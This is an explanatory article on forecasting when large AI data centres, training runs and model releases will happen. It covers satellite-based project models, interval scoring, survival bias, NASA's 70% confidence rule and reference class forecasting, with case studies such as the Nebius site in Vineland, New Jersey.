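# Forecasting when large AI training runs and deployments will happen

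## What is being forecast, and how a dated forecast is judged

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make their largest AI models by running tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind, from the first computation to the final weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It needs a data centre with enough chips, electricity and cooling. The public may get to use the finished model months later, or never. Forecasters in this field predict when a data centre will open, when a training run will start and end, and when a company will release the resulting model. These forecasts concern particular projects over months or a few years, not when AI will reach some level of ability.

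Investors and suppliers want these dates because a late building delays revenue. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, wrote *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) as a sales pitch to them. Economists at the US central bank also want the dates, and in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues used project timelines to forecast national investment. AI companies need dates to plan their own capacity. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a 2025 estimate that one very large run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

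Outside evaluators and regulators have a newer interest in these forecasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and let regulators block its training or release. An evaluator who has to test a model before release needs some idea of when to have staff ready.

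### From announcement to release

Suppose a lab plans to train a new model in a data centre that has not been built yet. The project will pass through a series of milestones, which are events that someone could in principle put a date on.

A data center project starts with a public announcement, which is weak evidence about timing. The research firm SemiAnalysis warns that newcomers often announce enormous early-stage projects with aggressive schedules, although getting from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. Land clearing is better evidence, because it costs money and anyone with satellite images can see it. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 and began clearing land two months later, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026).

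The building shell (the walls and roof) comes next. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began construction in June 2024, finished the first shell within six months and opened the first phase in September 2025. In between, crews installed power and cooling equipment. Much of it stands outdoors, so outsiders can count the substations, generators and fans. Local permits often list what the builder intends to add.

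The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that ordinary satellite imagery cannot show the chips under a data center's roof or what they are doing. The research institute Epoch AI usually has to infer what chips are inside from who owns them and when the building opened. Its *Methodology* assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

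Outsiders have even less evidence of when a training run starts. Pretraining is the long main phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January, and people know about the change because Amodei wrote about it. The end of pretraining is no easier to observe. People learned in March 2026 that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" through press reports of an internal memo, which The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarised.

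After pretraining, the lab tunes the model, partly by having people score its answers. Amodei said in a 2024 interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, that internal tests and outside safety checks come next, often with groups in the US and the UK. Outsiders other than the testers see little of this process.

The last two milestones are mostly public. Limited release gives access to selected users, and general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The time between them can depend on people outside the lab. In May 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #167* that the White House had vetoed wider access to Mythos, an Anthropic model.

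The first and last steps in the chain can be observed, but most of the steps between them cannot, and one of those hidden steps is unreliable. Epoch AI often cannot tell which lab uses a given site, or how much of it, because the rental deals are secret. The imagined data centre could open on the predicted day and be used for its first year to answer customers' questions, while the new model is trained somewhere else.

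Even visible milestones need careful wording. A forecaster who says only that a data center will "open" can claim success either when construction finishes or when the site gets power. In Epoch AI's record for Abilene on 24 March 2026, two buildings were operational and two more looked complete but were not fully running, so either two or four could be counted as open. SynMax forecasts when construction will be completed. *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, published by SynMax, distinguishes that date from when the site gets power, but argues that the two usually fall close together.

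### Power and computing capacity

The same vagueness affects size. IT power is the electricity that the computers, storage and network equipment can draw. Facility power is the larger amount that the whole site can draw, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about the site. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. For Abilene in March 2026, it estimated 206 megawatts of IT power, 288 megawatts of facility power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are all capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

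Whether a forecast is correct can depend on whether it refers to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's IT power at about 824 megawatts by November 2026. At the March ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.4, facility power would be about 1,150 megawatts. A forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by November would therefore be correct for facility power but too early for IT power. The estimates are also rough. About 80% of the IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the date a site crossed a threshold is uncertain even in hindsight.

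### A range of dates

A forecast is better given as a range of dates with probabilities than as a single date, which is nearly always wrong and doesn't show how wrong it might be. For US data centre projects worth more than $250 million, Brandsaas and colleagues found that 10% took 10 months or less from the start of construction to completion, 50% took 18 months or less, and 90% took 35 months or less.

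Suppose construction of the imagined site starts in January 2027 and the project resembles those earlier ones. The forecast's 10% point is then November 2027, meaning the forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the building will be complete by then. The 50% point, or median, is July 2028, and the 90% point is December 2029. The span from the 10% point to the 90% point is an 80% date range. It is lopsided, with 8 months before the median and 17 after it, because a project can be delayed by years but cannot finish much faster than crews can build.

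The assumed resemblance matters a lot there. For data centre projects of all sizes, the same three points are 3, 9 and 17 months.

The range also assumes that the project will be completed. Developers abandoned about 30% of the large plans in the sample, nearly always before construction began. A newly announced project with a 30% chance of never being completed therefore has no 90% point, because its chance of being complete by any date is at most 70%. Its 50% point also moves later, to the date by which about 71% (0.5 divided by 0.7) of the projects that do get built would be complete. A forecaster who gives a date range for a project before construction begins should also state the chance that it will never be completed.

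### Coverage and sharpness

Coverage is the share of events that fell inside the ranges given for them. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 80% of events should fall inside them over the long run. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked eleven AI models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, and even the best model's ranges covered only 79.1% of the answers. Forecasts that give an "earliest" and "latest" date without a probability can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what share of events to expect between the two.

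Forecasters can easily get high coverage by making their ranges wide, so their forecasts should also be judged on sharpness, meaning how narrow the ranges are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, prefer the sharpest forecaster among those whose stated probabilities match what happens.

In an invented example, Ann and Ben each forecast how many months ten projects will take from the start of construction to opening, giving an 80% range for each project. Ann looks up how long past projects took and uses one range for all ten, while Ben studies each site.

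| Project | Opened after (months) | Ann's range | Ben's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10–35 | 10–15 |
| 2 | 14 | 10–35 | 12–18 |
| 3 | 15 | 10–35 | 13–19 |
| 4 | 17 | 10–35 | 11–16 (miss) |
| 5 | 18 | 10–35 | 15–21 |
| 6 | 20 | 10–35 | 17–24 |
| 7 | 22 | 10–35 | 18–25 |
| 8 | 25 | 10–35 | 21–28 |
| 9 | 29 | 10–35 | 24–32 |
| 10 | 41 | 10–35 (miss) | 26–36 (miss) |

Ann's coverage is slightly better than Ben's: her ranges contain the actual opening date for nine of the ten projects, and his do for eight. But her ranges don help a lab decide which of these sites to rent, because she gives projects 1 and 10 the same range even though they opened 29 months apart. Ben's ranges average under 7 months wide, compared with 25 for Ann's, and they place project 1's opening well before project 10's.

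Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster like Ann "climatological", after the weather forecaster who ignores current conditions and quotes the historical record. Statisticians use such forecasts as a reference, which is the right use for Ann's. Ben's site visits are worth paying for only if his forecasts are more accurate than hers.

The interval score, one of the measures that Qin and Andriushchenko use, combines both qualities in one number, and lower is better. It takes the width of the range and adds a penalty when the event falls outside:

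score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the range missed)

α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each month by which the range misses adds 10 points to the score. Ann averages 25 for width and 6 for her one miss, a total of 31. Ben averages 6.7 for width and 6 for his two misses, a total of 12.7. Carl, a colleague, names a two-month window for each project and misses seven of them by an average of four months. He scores 30, about as badly as Ann.

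Both of Ben's misses are on the late side. With well-calibrated 80% ranges, about one project in ten should open before its range begins and one in ten after it ends, so *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends checking the two ends separately. Two misses prove nothing about Ben, though, because ten projects are very few. Even well-calibrated 80% ranges would cover six or fewer of ten independent projects about one time in eight.

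### Unfinished projects and old forecasts

The table assumes that all ten projects have opened. In real tests, some are usually unfinished, and leaving them out makes forecasts look better than they were. Suppose all ten projects started in the same month and someone checks the forecasts 38 months later, when project 10 is still under construction. If the checker drops project 10 as undecided, Ann's record becomes nine out of nine and Ben's eight out of nine. But both forecasts for project 10 have already missed, because the last month in each range has passed.

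Dropping unfinished projects also distorts the past data people use to make new forecasts. After 24 months, only seven of the ten have opened, and those seven took 17 months on average, but the true average for all ten is 21. Forecasters can correct this by keeping the other three in the data as "at least 24 months so far", which survival analysis can handle.

The figures of 10, 18 and 35 months from Brandsaas and colleagues have this weakness because they come only from projects with a recorded completion. Among large projects, 48 have a recorded completion, against 113 with a recorded start. In a building boom many large projects are young, and those that have already finished are disproportionately the quick ones, so the three figures probably understate somewhat how long projects starting now will take.

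Forecasts also change before the outcome is known, so a fair test must use a specific vintage, meaning the forecast as it stood on a given day. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said that its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, according to FAS, the company was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase". An opening in December 2026 would be on time by the later forecast but more than a year late by the earlier one.

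Lists of projects also change after a forecast is made. SynMax kept a copy of its project list from 8 September 2025 and compared it with what had opened by the end of June 2026. About 10 gigawatts of data centres came online in that time, including 5.3 gigawatts from projects that SynMax added to its database only after the September date. Running the same test on the updated database would credit the September forecast with projects it did not include.

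## The case for models built project by project

SynMax, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI all forecast data centre openings with project models. A project model records which stages of construction a site has finished, then estimates its opening date from how long the remaining stages took at earlier sites. A developer can announce any opening date, but a data centre cannot run tens of thousands of chips without both electricity and cooling. Checking construction progress therefore lets forecasters reject many announced dates, often before the developer admits to a delay.

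SynMax sells its forecasts through its Vulcan tracking platform, and SemiAnalysis sells its own through a data centre model for investors and technology companies, so both have a reason to publicise the delays they caught and keep quiet about the ones they missed. Epoch AI's database is free to use.

### Announcements, images and filings

Developers announce far more than they build. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), developers had promised nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts of capacity for 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts.

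*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) uses examples to make SemiAnalysis's case for models built project by project. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a development partner and a customer. Energy Abundance promised 300 megawatts in 2026 at its Data City campus, but satellite images show no work there. A forecaster who copies these dates into a spreadsheet will later count both projects as delayed, although neither date was realistic.

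SemiAnalysis looks for commitments that cost the developer something. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite power source, and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are another good sign, because they require deposits.

Once construction starts, images can contradict a developer's claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 3 April, and that the steel was only nearing completion in one from August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". This is better evidence than a vendor's example because FAS doesn't sell forecasts, although the study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's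 database.

SemiAnalysis also claims to have predicted a delay from images. The developer Core Scientific had told investors that it would deliver 250 megawatts to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. An image from 29 October showed several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, with no cooling units. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the target and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported quarterly results.

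Forecasters have to check government filings to learn whether a planned power plant will get its permit, because images can't show this. For example, the public schedule for a campus that Oracle and the developer STACK are planning in New Mexico had it operating by late 2026, with electricity from gas turbines on the site. In March 2026 the state environment department postponed its decision on the turbines from April to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but also need gas. The state had refused the pipeline that was supposed to supply the gas a route across state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the pipeline.

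Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power at the New Mexico site to 2029. On 10 June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. It is too early to know who is right, but the filings contain specific reasons to doubt Oracle's date.

### From satellite images to a range of dates

A forecaster first has to find the site. Epoch AI starts from announcements, news reports and other databases, and sometimes knows only the county. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They distinguish data centres from warehouses by the power and cooling equipment outside.

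Epoch AI adds a planned data centre to its database only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so most of its forecasts reach no more than two or three years ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

The forecaster then dates each visible stage of construction. FAS lists eight stages, from site clearing through foundations, steel framing and roofing to the final testing of equipment. SynMax uses three (land clearing, first structures and completed construction) and checks 886 campuses with weekly satellite images. Epoch AI relies partly on free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs but not the fans on a cooling unit. Sharper images cost money and come at irregular intervals.

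Images can only narrow the end of a stage to a range of dates. If a roof is unfinished on 3 March and complete in the next clear image, on 20 April, the builders finished it sometime in those seven weeks.

The forecaster then applies the durations of earlier projects. SynMax measured the time between its three stages at 138 projects that were due to open in 2025. The median build was five months shorter than in its older data, so using the older durations would have produced forecast dates that were too late.

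SynMax leaves extreme cases out of its medians, including the worst delays and Meta's fastest builds, in which the company installed chips in fabric tents before the permanent building was ready. Dropping a few projects from each end hardly changes a median. The latest date in a range depends heavily on the worst delays, but SynMax keeps a record of the extremes for its ranges.

Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, the typical time needed to fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network. If builders finish a roof on 1 March 2027, the default start date is 29 July.

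If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI overrides the default and postpones the date until it has evidence of both. In the example, if a sharp image from early August showed no cooling units, Epoch AI would drop the July date and wait for an image that did show them. The rule gives a single date, not a range.

SynMax's model gives an earliest, median and latest date for each project, based on the fastest, average and slowest build times in its records. The earliest date is useful for spotting unrealistic promises. SynMax reports that in a test on 168 projects, nearly all the capacity promised for dates before its earliest estimates came late. The latest date is harder to interpret, because SynMax doesn't give a probability for it and more records would probably include a slower build.

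The range of forecast opening dates should narrow as construction advances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that earlier projects took 8 to 20 months from land clearing to a finished roof, and 4 to 9 months from roof to opening. If clearing at a new site starts in January 2027, the range runs from January 2028 to June 2029, a span of 17 months. If the roof is then finished in March 2028, the range becomes July to December 2028, a span of 5 months.

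### PERT and simulated schedules

The first of those two ranges is too wide because it allows for the slowest project at one stage also being the slowest at the next, which rarely happens. Project planners ran into the same problem decades ago, when they began to replace single estimates with ranges.

In the 1960s NASA used a method known as PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners gave an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate for each task. The usual formula combines them like this:

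expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

If installing the cooling will most likely take 5 months, but could take as little as 4 or as much as 12, the expected time is (4 + 4 × 5 + 12) / 6, or 6 months. That is a month longer than the most likely time, because the work could finish 7 months late but only 1 month early. The planner then adds up the expected times along the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence.

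NASA dropped PERT in 1967 because it had not improved estimates enough to justify its cost, according to the NASA inspector general's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015). NASA later returned to the idea with computers that could simulate a whole schedule thousands of times.

In each simulated run, the software picks a random duration for every task from its range. NASA OIG gives the example of two tasks that each take 5 to 10 days. One run might draw 7 and 5 days, and another 8 and 9. The total can be anything from 10 to 20 days, but totals near either end are rare. After thousands of runs, the planner counts how many finished by a given date. If 70% did, the estimated chance of finishing by that date is 70%.

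Planners can also add particular mishaps, each with a probability and the delay it would cause. They can then run the schedule with and without a mishap to see how much it matters.

### Why plans with parallel tasks run late

Simulation also corrects an error in the basic PERT calculation, which underestimates delays when tasks run in parallel. An early finish on one task can make up for a late finish on another if they run in sequence, but a step that needs several parallel tasks can't start until the last of them is finished.

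A data centre needs power, cooling and chips before it can open. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being ready by 1 June, and that the three are independent, meaning that a delay to one makes a delay to the others no more likely. The chance that all three are ready by then is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. Three managers can each report truthfully that they will probably be on time, and the opening will still probably be late. With six such tasks instead of three, the chance falls to 12%. To have a 70% chance of opening on 1 June with three tasks, each would need about an 89% chance of being ready.

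Suppose that each of the three is equally likely to be ready at any time between month 10 and month 20. Each is ready at month 15 on average, so the basic PERT calculation puts the opening at month 15. But the last of the three is ready at month 17.5 on average, so the plan is two and a half months too early even though no one has been careless or dishonest. The opening does not reach a 70% chance of having happened until about month 19.

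Assuming that delays are independent usually makes the problem look worse than it is. A single shortage of electricians can delay both the power and the cooling, so the two tend to be late or on time together. In that case, the chance that everything is ready is between 34% and 70%.

This supports using the measured durations of finished buildings, as SynMax does. A planner who builds a schedule task by task has to remember and estimate every parallel task. The time a real project took from first structures to completion already includes any weeks its builders spent waiting for the last delivery.

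### NASA's 70% rule

NASA has tested simulated schedules on a larger scale than any data centre forecaster. Since 2009 it has required space projects expected to cost more than $250 million to simulate cost and schedule together. The project team runs the simulation after the preliminary design and before NASA commits to a budget and launch date. Each run produces a total cost and a finishing date. NASA is supposed to choose a budget and a date such that 70% of the runs meet both, which it calls a 70% joint confidence level.

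A project is less likely to meet both its budget and its schedule than to meet either one. If the two were independent, a 70% chance of meeting each would give a 49% chance of meeting both. In practice, late projects also tend to cost more because people have to be paid for longer, so the chance of meeting both is usually higher than 49%.

NASA funds the project team at the 50% level or above. The department in charge keeps the rest of the project's budget in reserve and can move it between projects. Senior officials may approve exceptions to the levels set for both the total budget and the team's funding.

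The early results looked good. By August 2015, ten projects with such an analysis had launched. Five stayed within their development budgets, and only two went over by more than 10%. In the decade before the rule, 85% of comparable projects had gone over budget, with an average cost growth of 53%. If the new budgets were at the 70% level, at least seven of the ten projects should have stayed within them on average. Five or fewer would still do so by chance about one time in seven, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the budgets were set below that level.

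NASA OIG had several reasons for caution about the improvement. Most of the ten projects were smaller and simpler than those that followed. Three were analyzed only when NASA reset their budgets, after many of the problems had appeared. The managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that came in 17% under budget, credited good management and mature technology rather than the simulation.

The inspectors also examined nine projects closely and found significant weaknesses in the schedules, risk assessments or cost estimates of five. Several teams had started with their existing budget and date and looked up the corresponding confidence level, when they should have started with 70% confidence and worked out the budget and date. In 2012, NASA officials had told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about a related problem: a few projects had left out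 relevant costs and risks, such as the cost of the rocket.

Later audits are less encouraging and cover schedules in more detail. In May 2019, ten years into the rule, GAO found that NASA's major projects were an average of 13 months late and that their costs had grown by almost 28%. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) put the combined delay of the 18 projects then in development at 14 years, an average of about nine months each. Only two of the 18 had slipped in the previous year, by two months in total.

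An average delay can't show whether 70% of projects met their dates, because a few very late ones could account for most of the delay. The group's cost overruns are concentrated in this way, with the Orion crew capsule alone causing almost 75% of the $4.7 billion total.

NASA's experience suggests that simulation can help with budgets but doesn't guarantee that a project has a 70% chance of meeting its "70%" date. The result depends on the ranges people enter, and at NASA those people worked on the project and wanted it approved. NASA's Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency require historical data in these analyses.

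Data centre forecasters are better placed in this respect because they are outsiders, they can measure how long finished buildings took, and data centres resemble one another far more than spacecraft do. SynMax found that developers increasingly reuse standard designs, and that a project's size and location now make little difference to how quickly it is built.

### The Nebius site in New Jersey

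A data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, shows what this kind of tracking can detect and where it goes wrong. DataOne, a French developer, is building it for the cloud company Nebius, which will use it to supply Microsoft. In March 2025, Nebius set a goal of building it in 20 weeks and said that the first phase would go live that summer (*We're introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland*, 2025).

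Nebius announced a goal of twenty weeks, or 140 days. Epoch AI allows 150 days just for the work between a finished roof and first operation, so a forecaster using that rule would have had good reason to reject the goal on the day it was announced.

DataOne planned to save time with precast walls and prefabricated equipment, and aimed to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The walls and roof did go up remarkably fast. But some suppliers delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared DataOne's public targets with the cooling units visible on the roof:

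| Month | Capacity promised in March 2025 | Cooling visible in satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50 megawatts | Units for the first 25 megawatts going onto the roof |
| December 2025 | 100 megawatts | Units for the second 25 megawatts still incomplete |

In September a DataOne executive was still saying that the company was about to deliver the full 50 megawatts, but the images showed that this was impossible because half the cooling equipment was not yet on the roof. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 25 megawatts were ready in about October and the full 50 in January or February 2026. By that estimate, the work took ten or eleven months from March 2025 instead of the promised four, a pace SemiAnalysis still considers very fast for the industry.

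The size of the delay depends on the starting point. The first 50 megawatts were four or five months late against DataOne's public target of September. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) dates the first land clearing to May 2024, ten months before the announcement. Counted from then, the project took about 20 months, and a model that measures from land clearing would have to use this longer figure.

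Later images confirmed that the cooling had been installed. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* describes a satellite image from January 2026 showing the first building complete, with 32 cooling units on its roof. Epoch AI counted roughly 30 in a sharper image from 15 April, enough for the first phase, and estimated that the building had begun operating in early 2026. That estimate draws on SemiAnalysis's, so the two aren't independent.

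However, when SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 9 March 2026, it detected no heat from the data centre. SynMax's *Still Cold* reports that a second flight on 3 June found no heat from either of the two units listed as operational, more than seven months after the first unit had supposedly entered service. A third flight on 25 June found warm sections in the rooftop cooling and about 25 of the site's 62 generators running. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)* (2026) treats this as the first unambiguous sign that the building was operating.

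Nebius disagrees. It reported delivering the first batch of capacity to Microsoft in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, and told the *Financial Times* in March that every delivery had been on time.

Both accounts could be partly true. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building running at close to 50 megawatts should not look cold. But each flight captured only one moment, and Nebius could have handed over capacity that Microsoft was barely using. SynMax also sells thermal monitoring, so it benefits from publicity about a cold building. Based on its cooling units, the building could have operated from about February, and its heat shows that it was operating by late June. A forecast of its "opening" could have been scored against either of those dates or against Nebius's date in November.

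On 12 July Epoch AI saw several more cooling units on the ground, apparently unconnected, and kept its estimate at 50 megawatts, half of what DataOne had promised for the end of 2025.

By then the main obstacle was electricity. The local grid could supply only about 5 megawatts, and DataOne had planned to generate the rest with gas engines on site. Its air permit stalled because New Jersey's regulator was considering whether to treat the data centre and a neighbouring glass factory as a single source of pollution, which could have added one or two years. In May 2026 Nebius announced that it would use fuel cells instead.

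In the meantime the site ran on temporary generators. The news organisation Floodlight filmed at least 45 of them operating in August and reported that they had no permits (*One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*). By November DataOne was shutting them down faster than Nebius had expected. Microsoft is now due to receive slightly more than half of its capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting, *Nebius plans to spend $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026).

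A model that timed only the walls, roof and cooling would have missed this second delay. The permit filings gave some warning months earlier, because they showed that DataOne had no approved way to power the site.

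## The case for starting from past overruns

A forecaster could have expected the Vineland data centre to open late without knowing anything about its air permit, because most large projects finish late. Reference class forecasting uses this pattern to predict an opening date. The forecaster gathers finished, comparable projects (the reference class), works out how late they were, and assumes the new project will be about as late.

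### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described a "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take even after long experience of missing deadlines. Scientists, writers and engineers repairing power stations all do it. People often do it even when they are penalized for underestimating.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed overruns to the way people plan. A planner usually thinks through the steps of the job and pictures them going roughly as intended. But a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. As with parallel tasks, small risks add up to a large one. People intuitively underestimate the combined risk, and those who add some slack tend to stay too close to their original date.

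Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that Kahneman once saw this happen in his own team. The team was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same point. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate of no more than 30 months. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

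Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, also attributes some overruns to sponsors who deliberately understate costs because an honest figure might lose them funding. A data centre developer looking for a tenant is similarly tempted to promise too early a completion date. The record of finished projects reflects both wishful thinking and lying, so a forecaster who relies on it doesn't have to decide which one explains a developer's date.

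### From ten past slips to a date

Flyvbjerg sets out three steps. The forecaster chooses a class that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then places the new project in that distribution.

Suppose a developer starts construction in January 2027 and plans to open in September 2028, 20 months later. The forecaster finds ten finished data centres and records each slip as a percentage of the planned construction time, so that long and short projects can go into the same list. The slips here are invented:

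| Slip of past project | New project's construction time with the same slip | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 19 months | August 2028 |
| 0% | 20 months | September 2028 |
| 5% | 21 months | October 2028 |
| 10% | 22 months | November 2028 |
| 15% | 23 months | December 2028 |
| 25% | 25 months | February 2029 |
| 30% | 26 months | March 2029 |
| 50% | 30 months | July 2029 |
| 90% | 38 months | March 2030 |
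| 200% | 60 months | January 2032 |

Eight of the ten slipped by 50% or less, so 80% of them would have opened by July 2029. The median slip was 20%, which gives January 2029. Only two would have opened by the developer's own date.

In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring local authorities to correct their budgets in this way. Of 172 finished road projects, 80% had gone over budget by 32% or less. A council that wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore had to budget £132 million for a project estimated at £100 million.

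### Why the average misleads

The average slip in the table is 42%, about twice the median, mostly because one project slipped by 200%. Without that project, the average would be 24%. If it had slipped by 400%, the average would be 62%, but the 80th-percentile date would still be July 2029.

Computing projects have such extremes. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. The other five in six must have come in roughly 8% under budget on average, so neither group's average was close to 27%.

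*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) later collected data on 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. Among the 4,677 with cost overrun figures, the median project cost what was budgeted, but the average ratio of actual to planned cost was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a software project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

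They found that the large overruns follow a power law. Among projects whose ratio of actual to planned cost is above some threshold x₀, the share with a ratio above x is

share = (x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

A lower α means a fatter tail, so extreme cases are more common. For costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated a threshold of 2 and an α of 2.3, so each doubling of x multiplies the share by 0.41. Of the projects that cost at least twice their budget, about 41% cost more than four times their budget, and 16% more than eight times. A bell curve fitted to ordinary projects would assign such cases almost no probability.

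When α is below 3, the variance is infinite, so the measured spread keeps increasing as the sample grows, because eventually one project outweighs all the earlier ones. The average of a few dozen projects then depends largely on whether they include an extreme case.

Schedule overruns are less extreme. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the threshold was 1.08 and α was 3.3. By these figures, a project planned for 12 months that runs at least 8% late, taking 13 months or more, has about a 20% chance of taking more than 26 months and a 4% chance of taking more than 52. Among projects at least 8% late, the median overrun is 46% and the mean is 91%.

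The true record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached shared their data, and companies that track their projects carefully may also run them better. The sample also leaves out abandoned projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They simulated systems of 300 parts, with one part linked to 75 others, and the overruns followed a power law. This shows that their explanation could work, but they had built the heavily linked part into the simulation themselves.

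### Objections and replies

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies of the method. Many of the problems they report come from the choice of class. A broad class such as "roads" contains many projects that differ a lot from one another, while a narrow one may contain only a few projects. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained.

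Ten past projects are too few even for the simple example above. If they are ranked from smallest slip to largest, a new project from the same class has only a 73% chance (8 in 11) of slipping no more than the eighth. To get above 80%, the forecaster has to use the ninth, which moves the date from July 2029 to March 2030. One more or one fewer badly delayed project in the list could change the forecast by eight months.

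Databases of past overruns disagree, so more data doesn't settle everything. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports an average cost overrun of 36.7% for hydroelectric projects. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* reports that the figure for hydroelectric dams is 75% in Flyvbjerg's database of about 16,000 projects.

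One reply is to give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues also recommend clear rules for which projects to include. Forecasters should write those rules down before they look at how late the projects ran, since someone who wants a late date can usually find a class of projects that produces one.

It is also unclear how much the method improves forecasts in practice. In 420 Turkish public building projects, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that adding past overruns to the original cost estimates made them more accurate. In 23 construction projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat Monte Carlo simulation, the technique behind NASA's simulated schedules. Their earlier study of a single project found that it did so only when the past projects were similar enough. But Themsen followed a large Danish public project and saw no improvement,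 and Fridgeirsson found that Iceland's road authority was already forecasting well enough without the method.

Most of this evidence is about costs, not dates. It supports the modest claim that forecasts using past overruns improve on a sponsor's first estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues think there is too little evidence to show which of the more elaborate versions of the method works best.

Some critics doubt that optimism is the main cause of overruns, and point to complexity and honest error instead. The cause matters less for forecasting dates, because the slips are real either way. A more practical worry is that sponsors will submit lower estimates if they know someone will add 30% to them. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that an independent unit should make the correction, and hope that rewards for accuracy will help.

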